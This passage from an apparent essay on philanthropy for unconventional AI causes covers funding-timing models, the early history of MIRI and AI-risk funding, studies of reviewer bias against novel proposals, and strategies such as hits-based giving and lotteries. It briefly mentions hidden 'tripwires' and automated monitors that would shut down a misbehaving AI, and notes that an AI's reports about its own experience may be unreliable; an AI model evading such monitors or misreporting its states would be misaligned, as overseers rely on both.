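A simple example shows how growth competes with nearsightedness. A donor can wait ten years and then hire one researcher who knows exactly what to work on, which counts as a value of 1. Alternatively, the donor can start building the field now. The workforce that results grows by a fraction g each year for ten years, but only a fraction r of it proves relevant. The value of starting now is

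V = (1 + g)¹⁰ × r.

If growth is 10 percent a year and 30 percent of the workforce proves relevant, V is 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78, so the donor should wait. If growth is 20 percent, V is 6.2 × 0.3 = 1.86, so the donor should start. Waiting and starting are equally good when growth is about 13 percent.

If the waiting donor invests the money and earns 3 percent a year, starting is better only if growth exceeds about 16 percent. But the early donor could teach people skills that are useful for many problems. If that raised the relevant share to 60 percent, starting would be better even at 10 percent growth, with a value of 1.56. This is why Ord preferred flexible resources such as money, influence and broadly trained people.

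Donors can't easily look up the right growth rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites an estimate that the funds available to effective altruism grew by 37 percent a year from 2015 to 2021, to about $46 billion. But that total included the fortunes of FTX's founders, and much of the growth came from rising asset prices, so early field-building did not cause all of it.

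### Cotton-Barratt's case for preparing early

The example assumes the problem can wait ten years. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, only people working now can help make it safe, and each additional person matters more because few will have done this work. Many others will have time to prepare if it arrives later.

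He compared work that would help if human-level AI came within 20 years ("soon") with work that would help if it came 20 to 70 years from then ("later"). He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so one more unit of effort is worth less when the total is already large. In his first model, the value of "soon" work relative to "later" work is

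V(soon) / V(later) = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

Here p is the probability of each arrival time, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total effort eventually devoted to the problem. Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at his institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, preparing for an early arrival was about three times as valuable as preparing for a later one, even though the researchers thought an early arrival much less likely.

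The first model leaves out growth, Ord's main reason for starting early. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent increase today remains a 1 percent increase until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. With his colleagues' median estimates, the value of "soon" work relative to "later" work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so "later" work is about 1.5 times as valuable.

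He designed the models to err in opposite directions, and concluded only weakly that the field should do more to prepare for an early arrival. The estimates came from between five and eight people and varied so much that the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every quantity and about 150 with the highest.

His argument also changes the earlier example. Suppose the problem might arrive after five years instead of ten. If it arrived early, the donor who waited would have nothing, while the donor who started at 10 percent growth would have 1.1⁵ × 0.3 = 0.48. Starting now is better if the chance of an early arrival is above about 31 percent. If each researcher is worth three times as much when the problem arrives early, because so few have worked on it, that threshold falls to about 13 percent.

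Cotton-Barratt thought the prospect of embarrassment discourages people from preparing for the unlikely case that AI comes soon. Preparing for a 1 percent chance may be a good bet, but 99 times out of 100 the work will look like a waste of time afterwards. He also thought that if a field seems confident that AI is coming soon and it doesn't, people may be less willing to listen later.

Ord accepted the argument and added it to his essay as a major reason for early technical work. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that people concerned about it should plan a portfolio of work for different arrival times.

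### What happened with AI risk

The history of AI risk offers a partial test of these arguments. The Singularity Institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a few years its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become more worried about the dangers, and the institute changed its purpose. This was what Ord calls course setting, and it was easy because the organisation was tiny.

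The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. It still did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

A conversation the next year between GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky and the donor Jaan Tallinn shows how hard the work was to judge. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", automated mechanisms hidden from a powerful AI that would shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn conceded that nobody could assess their exact value because of the "unknown gap" before anyone might need them. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. The institute's plans were also scattered. Interview notes by Karnofsky (2011) describe a proposed panel of experts on poorly understood topics such as diet.

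In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, that its work might even increase the danger, and that its staff and structure were unsuitable. He also objected that developers could build AI as a "tool" that offers advice and leaves people to act on it, as a map service suggests a route. He rejected the argument that even a small chance of the institute being right justified supporting it.

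Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour. The refusal in 2012 was therefore mostly a judgement on the organisation and its arguments. A better-run group with clearer papers might have done better with the same strange idea.

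By 2013 the institute, now called MIRI, was focused on mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that it was running workshops and that Yudkowsky planned to write up a list of open problems. Paul Christiano, a young researcher, was developing a result on how a formal system could assign probabilities to statements about itself, which had come out of a November 2012 workshop.

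Opinion changed quickly over the next two years. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In January 2015 AI researchers and people worried about AI risk met in Puerto Rico, and soon afterwards Elon Musk gave $10 million to a research programme on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, added money to the programme that year and began to treat AI risk as a priority. AI systems had also improved rapidly since 2012, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from better arguments, better-known advocates or better AI.

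Karnofsky (2016) later explained how he had changed his mind. Most of the MIRI supporters he had met seemed to argue that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity, and for some time he thought the main disagreement was about how to treat tiny chances of enormous benefits. By 2016 he put the chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years at 10 percent or more. At that level, a donor can take the risk seriously without any special rule for tiny probabilities.

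The early years mattered more for the people who joined than for the research. MIRI's alignment research disappointed its leaders, much as one would expect from Ord's argument about nearsightedness, but the institute's events and writings helped bring in researchers and donors. Christiano's 2012 mathematics plays little part in current AI, though a method he later helped develop for training AI on human preferences became standard in chatbots. He might have entered the field without MIRI, so the institute can't claim all the credit. Tallinn's tripwires were hard to evaluate in 2011, but AI companies now use automated monitors for a related purpose.

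Researchers also made the subject easier for others to accept. In 2016 Christiano, Dario Amodei and several colleagues described safety problems in ordinary machine learning terms, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. A machine learning student could work on such a problem without first accepting a theory about superintelligence. Describing the problems this way was close to what Hook recommends for a premature claim.

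A large grant to MIRI in 2012 would probably have paid mostly for mathematics that it later abandoned. The same money might have done much more good if it had paid to train people who cared about safety in machine learning. Refusing MIRI was defensible, but few other organisations were doing the work, and a funder could have tried to start one. This is also a single case, which people remember because the cause grew. Other groups that started early on strange problems may have left nothing behind.

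### Whether digital minds can wait for advanced AI

Some participants in the debate over Good Ventures' withdrawal argued that work on digital minds should wait until AI is far more advanced. This is a strong version of Ord's nearsightedness argument. Theories of consciousness conflict, and today's language models may have little in common with the minds that eventually exist in vast numbers. If people keep control of advanced AI, they could set thousands of highly capable systems to work on the philosophy and neuroscience of consciousness. A donor who accepts this argument should fund AI safety first, because people who have lost control of AI can't count on it to do that work for them.

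The plan works only if people can still act on the answers when they arrive. In its 2026 request for proposals, Longview Philanthropy wrote that society "may soon make lasting choices, deliberately or not" about the position of AI systems. The worry is lock-in, where a choice becomes very hard to reverse. Companies might build their businesses on running millions of AI systems without limits on how they treat them. Users might become attached to AI companions and demand rights for systems that feel nothing. In either case, many people would have reason to resist change once better evidence arrived.

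Governments can also decide whether AI systems are sentient before scientists do. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. If it became law, legislators could repeal it, but someone would first have to persuade them to.

An advanced AI's reports about its own experience might also be unreliable. Developers influence how their models talk about feelings, so a future system that denied being conscious or claimed to suffer might only be repeating what its makers had taught it. People would need an independent way to check such reports, and they would need to trust that method before the reports mattered.

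These replies don't make every question urgent. Whether consciousness requires a living body can probably wait, and human researchers may not settle it soon anyway. It is harder to postpone deciding what companies and governments should do in the meantime. Longview asked for work on governance in a world where scientific understanding "might not be much better than today's". One possibility it listed is "if-then" commitments, in which an organisation promises to take certain steps if specified evidence appears. The organisation can make this promise without a finished theory and revise it later.

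Early work can itself cause lock-in. If advocates convinced the public too soon that AI systems have feelings, sympathy might stop people from restricting or shutting down a dangerous system. Longview warns about both this and the opposite mistake of denying future evidence that a system has experiences. Donors who worry about both should prefer research and reversible policies to campaigns for permanent rights or bans.

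The time available has been shorter than early planners expected. In 2014, Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote about the risk that advanced AI would arrive in less than ten years, and argued that donors should probably spend more on making it safe.

Companies have already begun to act on digital minds. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations. Almost a year later, Longview was still seeking research on the costs and benefits of such measures and on whether they create unintended risks. By then, it was too late for that research to inform the original decision. Anthropic can still remove the feature, so the decision is not locked in, but the case shows that a company may act before independent researchers have studied the question.

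Training people takes longer than making such decisions. Longview reports that in the year before its call, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both hired people to work on these questions and several mentorship programmes began supporting digital minds projects. Someone who starts a two-year fellowship from the 2026 round will finish in 2028 or later. A donor who waits for companies and governments to ask for advice will therefore have to rely on whoever earlier donors chose to train.

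## When caution protects a field and when it blocks discovery

A donor considering an unconventional AI cause can make a harmful grant, which funds work that damages other people or the donor's standing, or a wrongful refusal, which leaves a valuable cause without money. Statisticians would call these mistakes a false positive and a false negative. A donor who refuses all unconventional causes will never make a harmful grant to one, but will also miss all the valuable ones. How much caution makes sense depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

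### Why donors rarely hear about the causes they missed

A harmful grant has a date, an amount and a recipient, so critics can trace it to the donor, as they did with Wytham Abbey. But when a funder wrongly rejects a project, the work often never happens, and nobody learns what it would have achieved. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which scientists gave up between a third and a half of their rejected projects.

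Few people have studied what happens to research projects after funders reject them. Moniz, Druckman and Freese followed applicants to an American programme that pays for survey experiments. They found that time for research influenced whether rejected applicants went ahead anyway more than other resources did. They think cheaper kinds of survey made it possible to proceed without the grant. A philosopher who studies AI consciousness may not need expensive equipment either, but grants in that field mostly pay for time, the resource that mattered most in the study.

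When a funder wrongly rejects a project, the mistake usually becomes visible only if someone else funds it. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes how the biochemist David Baker struggled to get steady funding from traditional sources for his work using machine learning to design proteins. Coefficient began supporting his laboratory in 2017, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. If Coefficient had also refused, the other funders' mistake would have been much harder to see. But Baker was already a leader in his field, and a less prominent scientist with an equally good idea might have found no funder at all.

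Donors who learn only from the mistakes they can see will become more cautious over time. Each scandal gives them a reason to tighten their rules, and no comparable event prompts them to relax those rules. Their staff also have an incentive to be cautious, because a program officer may have to answer for an embarrassing grant but seldom for a rejected application.

Some harmful grants are also hard to notice. A safety grant that helped researchers build more powerful AI might never make the news, and the donor might count it as a success. Donors whose caution comes from fear of bad press can therefore reject a harmless but odd project and fund a dangerous one that looks respectable.

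### How other donors change the decision

Suppose a strange cause has a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does none. Funding it carries a 10 percent chance of a scandal that does 10 units of harm. These numbers are invented, and they already allow for what the donor's money could have done elsewhere. The expected good from the cause is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, and the expected harm from scandal is 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit.

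Refusing doesn't lose the whole 5 units if another donor might step in. If the chance of that is q, the donor should fund the cause when

0.05 × 100 × (1 − q) > 0.1 × 10.

| Chance that another donor steps in | Expected loss from refusing | Expected cost of scandal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | Fund |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Fund |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 | Decline |

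The same caution can therefore be harmless in one field and block discovery in another. If there are eight other donors and each independently has a 20 percent chance of stepping in, the donor should decline, because refusal loses only 0.84. In a field with no other donors, refusal loses 5. If all eight follow the same adviser's recommendations, they are effectively one donor with a 20 percent chance of stepping in, and refusal loses 4.

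A donor can easily overestimate the chance that others will step in, since they may be waiting too. A donor who relies on others should have evidence such as another donor's stated interest, not just the size of the field.

The calculation also depends on a scandal hurting only the donor who made the grant. If a scandal would hurt neighbouring causes no matter who paid, declining prevents it only when nobody else funds the work. Declining then saves 1 × (1 − q) and loses 5 × (1 − q), so funding is better whenever there is any chance that the others will decline too. A donor who mainly worries about harm to neighbouring causes therefore can't justify a refusal by saying that somebody else will probably fund the work.

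Caution is easiest to defend when the worst outcome is much worse than embarrassment. If the research had a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause a disaster with 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm would be 10, twice the expected benefit. The donor should refuse even if no one else is funding the field, and should hope that nobody else steps in. The unilateralist's curse becomes a serious concern in such cases.

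Most research on digital minds seems closer to the embarrassment example. Good Ventures' withdrawal probably did less damage to this research than to wild animal welfare, where fewer donors stepped in.

### What reviewers do with novel proposals

Evidence about wrongful refusals is better for science funding than for philanthropy. Boudreau and colleagues altered a real grant competition on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them.

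A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms. Boudreau and colleagues then measured each proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research.

A little novelty helped a proposal's score, and the penalty for novelty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line through the results misses that benefit, but it puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, about one standard deviation of the scores. The penalty remained after Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the proposal's subject, its length and the author's publication record.

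The study assigned reviewers at random but couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were, and it had no measure of their actual quality. Highly novel projects may fail more often, in which case the reviewers were right to give them lower scores. The study is therefore good evidence that expert reviewers score very novel proposals lower, but weaker evidence that reviewers undervalue such proposals.

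Because reviewers were assigned at random, the study also gives firm evidence that those whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. A funder who sends a digital minds proposal to consciousness researchers might therefore get lower scores than one who asks scientists in general, and should not read every low score as a sign that the subject is absurd.

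Discussion among reviewers may add to the caution. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in real medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other experts and could then change their own. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none changed them.

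Reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.76 points compared with those who saw scores similar to theirs, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. But a reviewer who had given a very high score could only be shown lower ones, so the fairest comparison covers the 430 reviews with middling scores, where reviewers could be shown either higher or lower scores. In that group, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 points up, or 0.66 and 0.50 after adjusting for the original score. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the difference between the downward and upward changes, with or without the adjustment.

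The reviewers' written explanations fit the idea that criticism has more influence than praise. Those who had seen lower scores tended to look for weaknesses they had missed, while those who had seen similar or higher scores more often wrote that they were confident in their own judgement. Where the invented scores happened to match what other reviewers really thought, even modest score changes would have displaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. Lane and colleagues didn't measure how risky the proposals were or what became of them, so it's unknown whether the displaced projects were unconventional or valuable.

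How agencies combine scores may also matter. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that agencies typically use a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. A proposal with scores of 10, 9 and 2 averages 7 and loses to one with three scores of 7.5, even though two reviewers thought the first outstanding. A funder could look for proposals that divide reviewers, but this might miss many novel ones, because Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others.

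### What happens when a funder tolerates failure

A more encouraging study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), compared two groups of similarly accomplished biomedical scientists after they had received funding. The first group had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives researchers long appointments, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The second group mostly depended on the National Institutes of Health, the main American agency for medical research, which used shorter grants with more specific plans.

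The Howard Hughes scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures is consistent with the scientists taking bigger risks.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose these scientists for their promise, and careful matching may not fully correct for that choice. The science blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true", and notes that the institute supports a narrow elite. Azoulay is unsure whether the model would work on a larger scale. A young field such as digital minds has few people with the track record that made the Howard Hughes scientists a reasonable bet.

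Private philanthropy most resembles academic review when a grant adviser's staff score applications and discuss them with colleagues. It differs when a rich person decides alone, because that person can ignore an average score but, unlike an anonymous reviewer, has a personal reputation at stake. The medical proposals were also unusual in a way that newspapers would not mock. If reviewers mark down an unfamiliar combination of medical topics, they could also mark down a proposal about chatbot suffering for being unfamiliar, and it could then lose its funding because it is embarrassing.

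### Hits-based giving

Funders who accept that they miss good causes can change how they make decisions in several ways. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that a philanthropist should be willing to back projects that are more than 90 percent likely to fail, as long as the few successes are large enough. He would treat a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths and a grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 as equally promising, because they have the same expected value.

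Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success, because each requirement would exclude most neglected ideas. It wanted few people to make each decision, since compromises among many people tend to be defensible but unremarkable. Karnofsky also worried that staff would avoid good grants that they expected to be hard to justify in public. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal documents, and other people later wrote the public versions.

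In the worked example, hits-based giving leads a donor to take the 5 percent chance seriously, but it doesn't reduce the harm a scandal would do. It does include checks, such as asking how much damage a project could do in the worst plausible case and whether other funders had turned it down for good reasons.

Its main weakness is that someone has to estimate the 5 percent. Coefficient Giving now writes that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. If the true chance of success were 1.5 percent and another donor would step in half the time, refusal would lose only 0.75 units and the donor should decline. An enthusiastic program officer could easily make an error of that size.

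The historical evidence is also selective. Karnofsky pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. In a footnote he conceded that people remember successes, but replied that these donors would already have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their subjects. That is only a partial answer, because it leaves out how many failures there were for each success. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 to have it done. (He had written the post on weirdness points two years earlier under the name Hurford.)

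Coefficient Giving lists some disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technology that might suppress malaria mosquitoes, have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy of better pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came. These examples show that it is willing to fail, but in respectable causes. Good Ventures' withdrawal from digital minds showed that a donor can accept a high risk of failure and still refuse the other burdens of a strange grant.

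### Small exploratory grants

A donor who doubts the 5 percent figure can pay for a cheap study before deciding. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the cause is valuable or worthless. The chance that a cause is valuable after a favourable result is then

P(valuable | favourable) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

A favourable result can reverse a refusal. When another donor would step in 90 percent of the time, the original calculation favoured declining. After the favourable result, declining would lose about 1.7 units, so the donor should fund the cause.

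But the study's benefit is small in this example. Results would be favourable only 23 percent of the time, and the donor would still risk a scandal after each favourable result. On average the study improves the outcome by 0.17 units, or by 0.27 if another donor would step in half the time. If the study itself carried the full 10 percent chance of a scandal, its expected harm would far exceed its benefit. Exploratory grants therefore help a nervous donor only when a small grant attracts much less criticism than a large one.

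This is plausible for a quiet literature review or a feasibility study like the one on molecular manufacturing that Congress dropped, but less so for a grant whose title alone would make headlines. Even a tiny grant can also take up a donor's attention, which was one of Moskovitz's main complaints.

Faster approval can reduce that burden. Coefficient Giving lets experienced staff approve some grants on short timelines, and one went from proposal to approval in three days. Donors could still mistake a cheap study for a final verdict. In the example, one in five valuable causes gets an unfavourable result, and a field with little money may never get a second study.

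### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the clearly weak applications, accept any clearly excellent ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen some of its exploratory grants by lot since 2013. The argument for partial lotteries is that reviewers can't rank the middle group reliably. In the competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in reviewers' generosity explained another 19 percent.

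A lottery gives a strange but reasonable proposal the same chance of funding as its conventional rivals. Because it picks winners at random, the funder can also compare what winners and losers go on to achieve. If winners make important discoveries while losers abandon their projects, the funder has evidence that it has been refusing proposals it should have funded.

A private donor would need patience to learn much this way. If 5 percent of the projects in the draw are highly valuable, a funder that selects 20 at random has a 36 percent chance of funding no highly valuable ones (0.95²⁰). Selecting 100 would yield only about five.

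The larger problem is the screening before the lottery. If a proposal deserves a score of 7 but reviewers take off two points because it is unfamiliar, it never enters a draw that admits only scores above 6. A funder can set a lower bar, but then more weak proposals will win. The funder also needs someone with the power to remove dangerous projects, because a random draw is as likely to pick a dangerous project as one that is unusual but harmless.

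A lottery probably wouldn't do much to protect a famous donor from critics either. The Boudin episode suggests that people may blame whoever supplied the money, and saying the grant was drawn at random might sound worse than giving a reasoned defence.

### Announced exits and separate donors

A donor leaving a field can reduce the damage by giving notice and cutting grants gradually, which raises the chance that someone else will step in. Suppose a replacement has a 50 percent chance of appearing each year. In the worked example, leaving loses 2.5 units if the field collapses after one year. Two years of notice reduces the loss to 1.25 units, and three years to about 0.6.

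A donor who gives advance notice of leaving has to keep paying during the notice period, with the same risk of scandal as before. Notice also doesn't guarantee that grantees will find new donors, as nuclear researchers learned after the MacArthur Foundation left. Skilled staff may leave as soon as they hear the news, and other donors may take the withdrawal as a sign that the work is poor.

A donor can limit that last problem by naming the areas it is leaving and explaining why. A private briefing for other large donors would avoid some of the attacks Moskovitz expected from a public list, but it would leave out small donors and anyone the foundation didn't know.

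Sensitive work can also go to donors who have less to lose. If a scandal would do 2 units of harm to a little-known donor instead of 10, the expected harm falls from 1 to 0.2. That donor should fund the cause even when there is a 95 percent chance that somebody else would. Lightcone Commons makes this division of labour easier because no funder there can veto another's grant.

But a donor with little to lose may ignore the risk to others. Suppose the scandal still does 10 units of damage in total, 8 of them to neighbouring organisations. With no other donors in the field, a cause is worth funding overall only if its chance of being valuable is above 1 percent. A donor who counts only their own 2 units will fund it at anything above 0.2 percent. Causes between those two figures would get money and do more harm than good on average. A private donor can reduce this risk by asking the organisations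 that would share the blame how much damage they expect, without giving them a veto.
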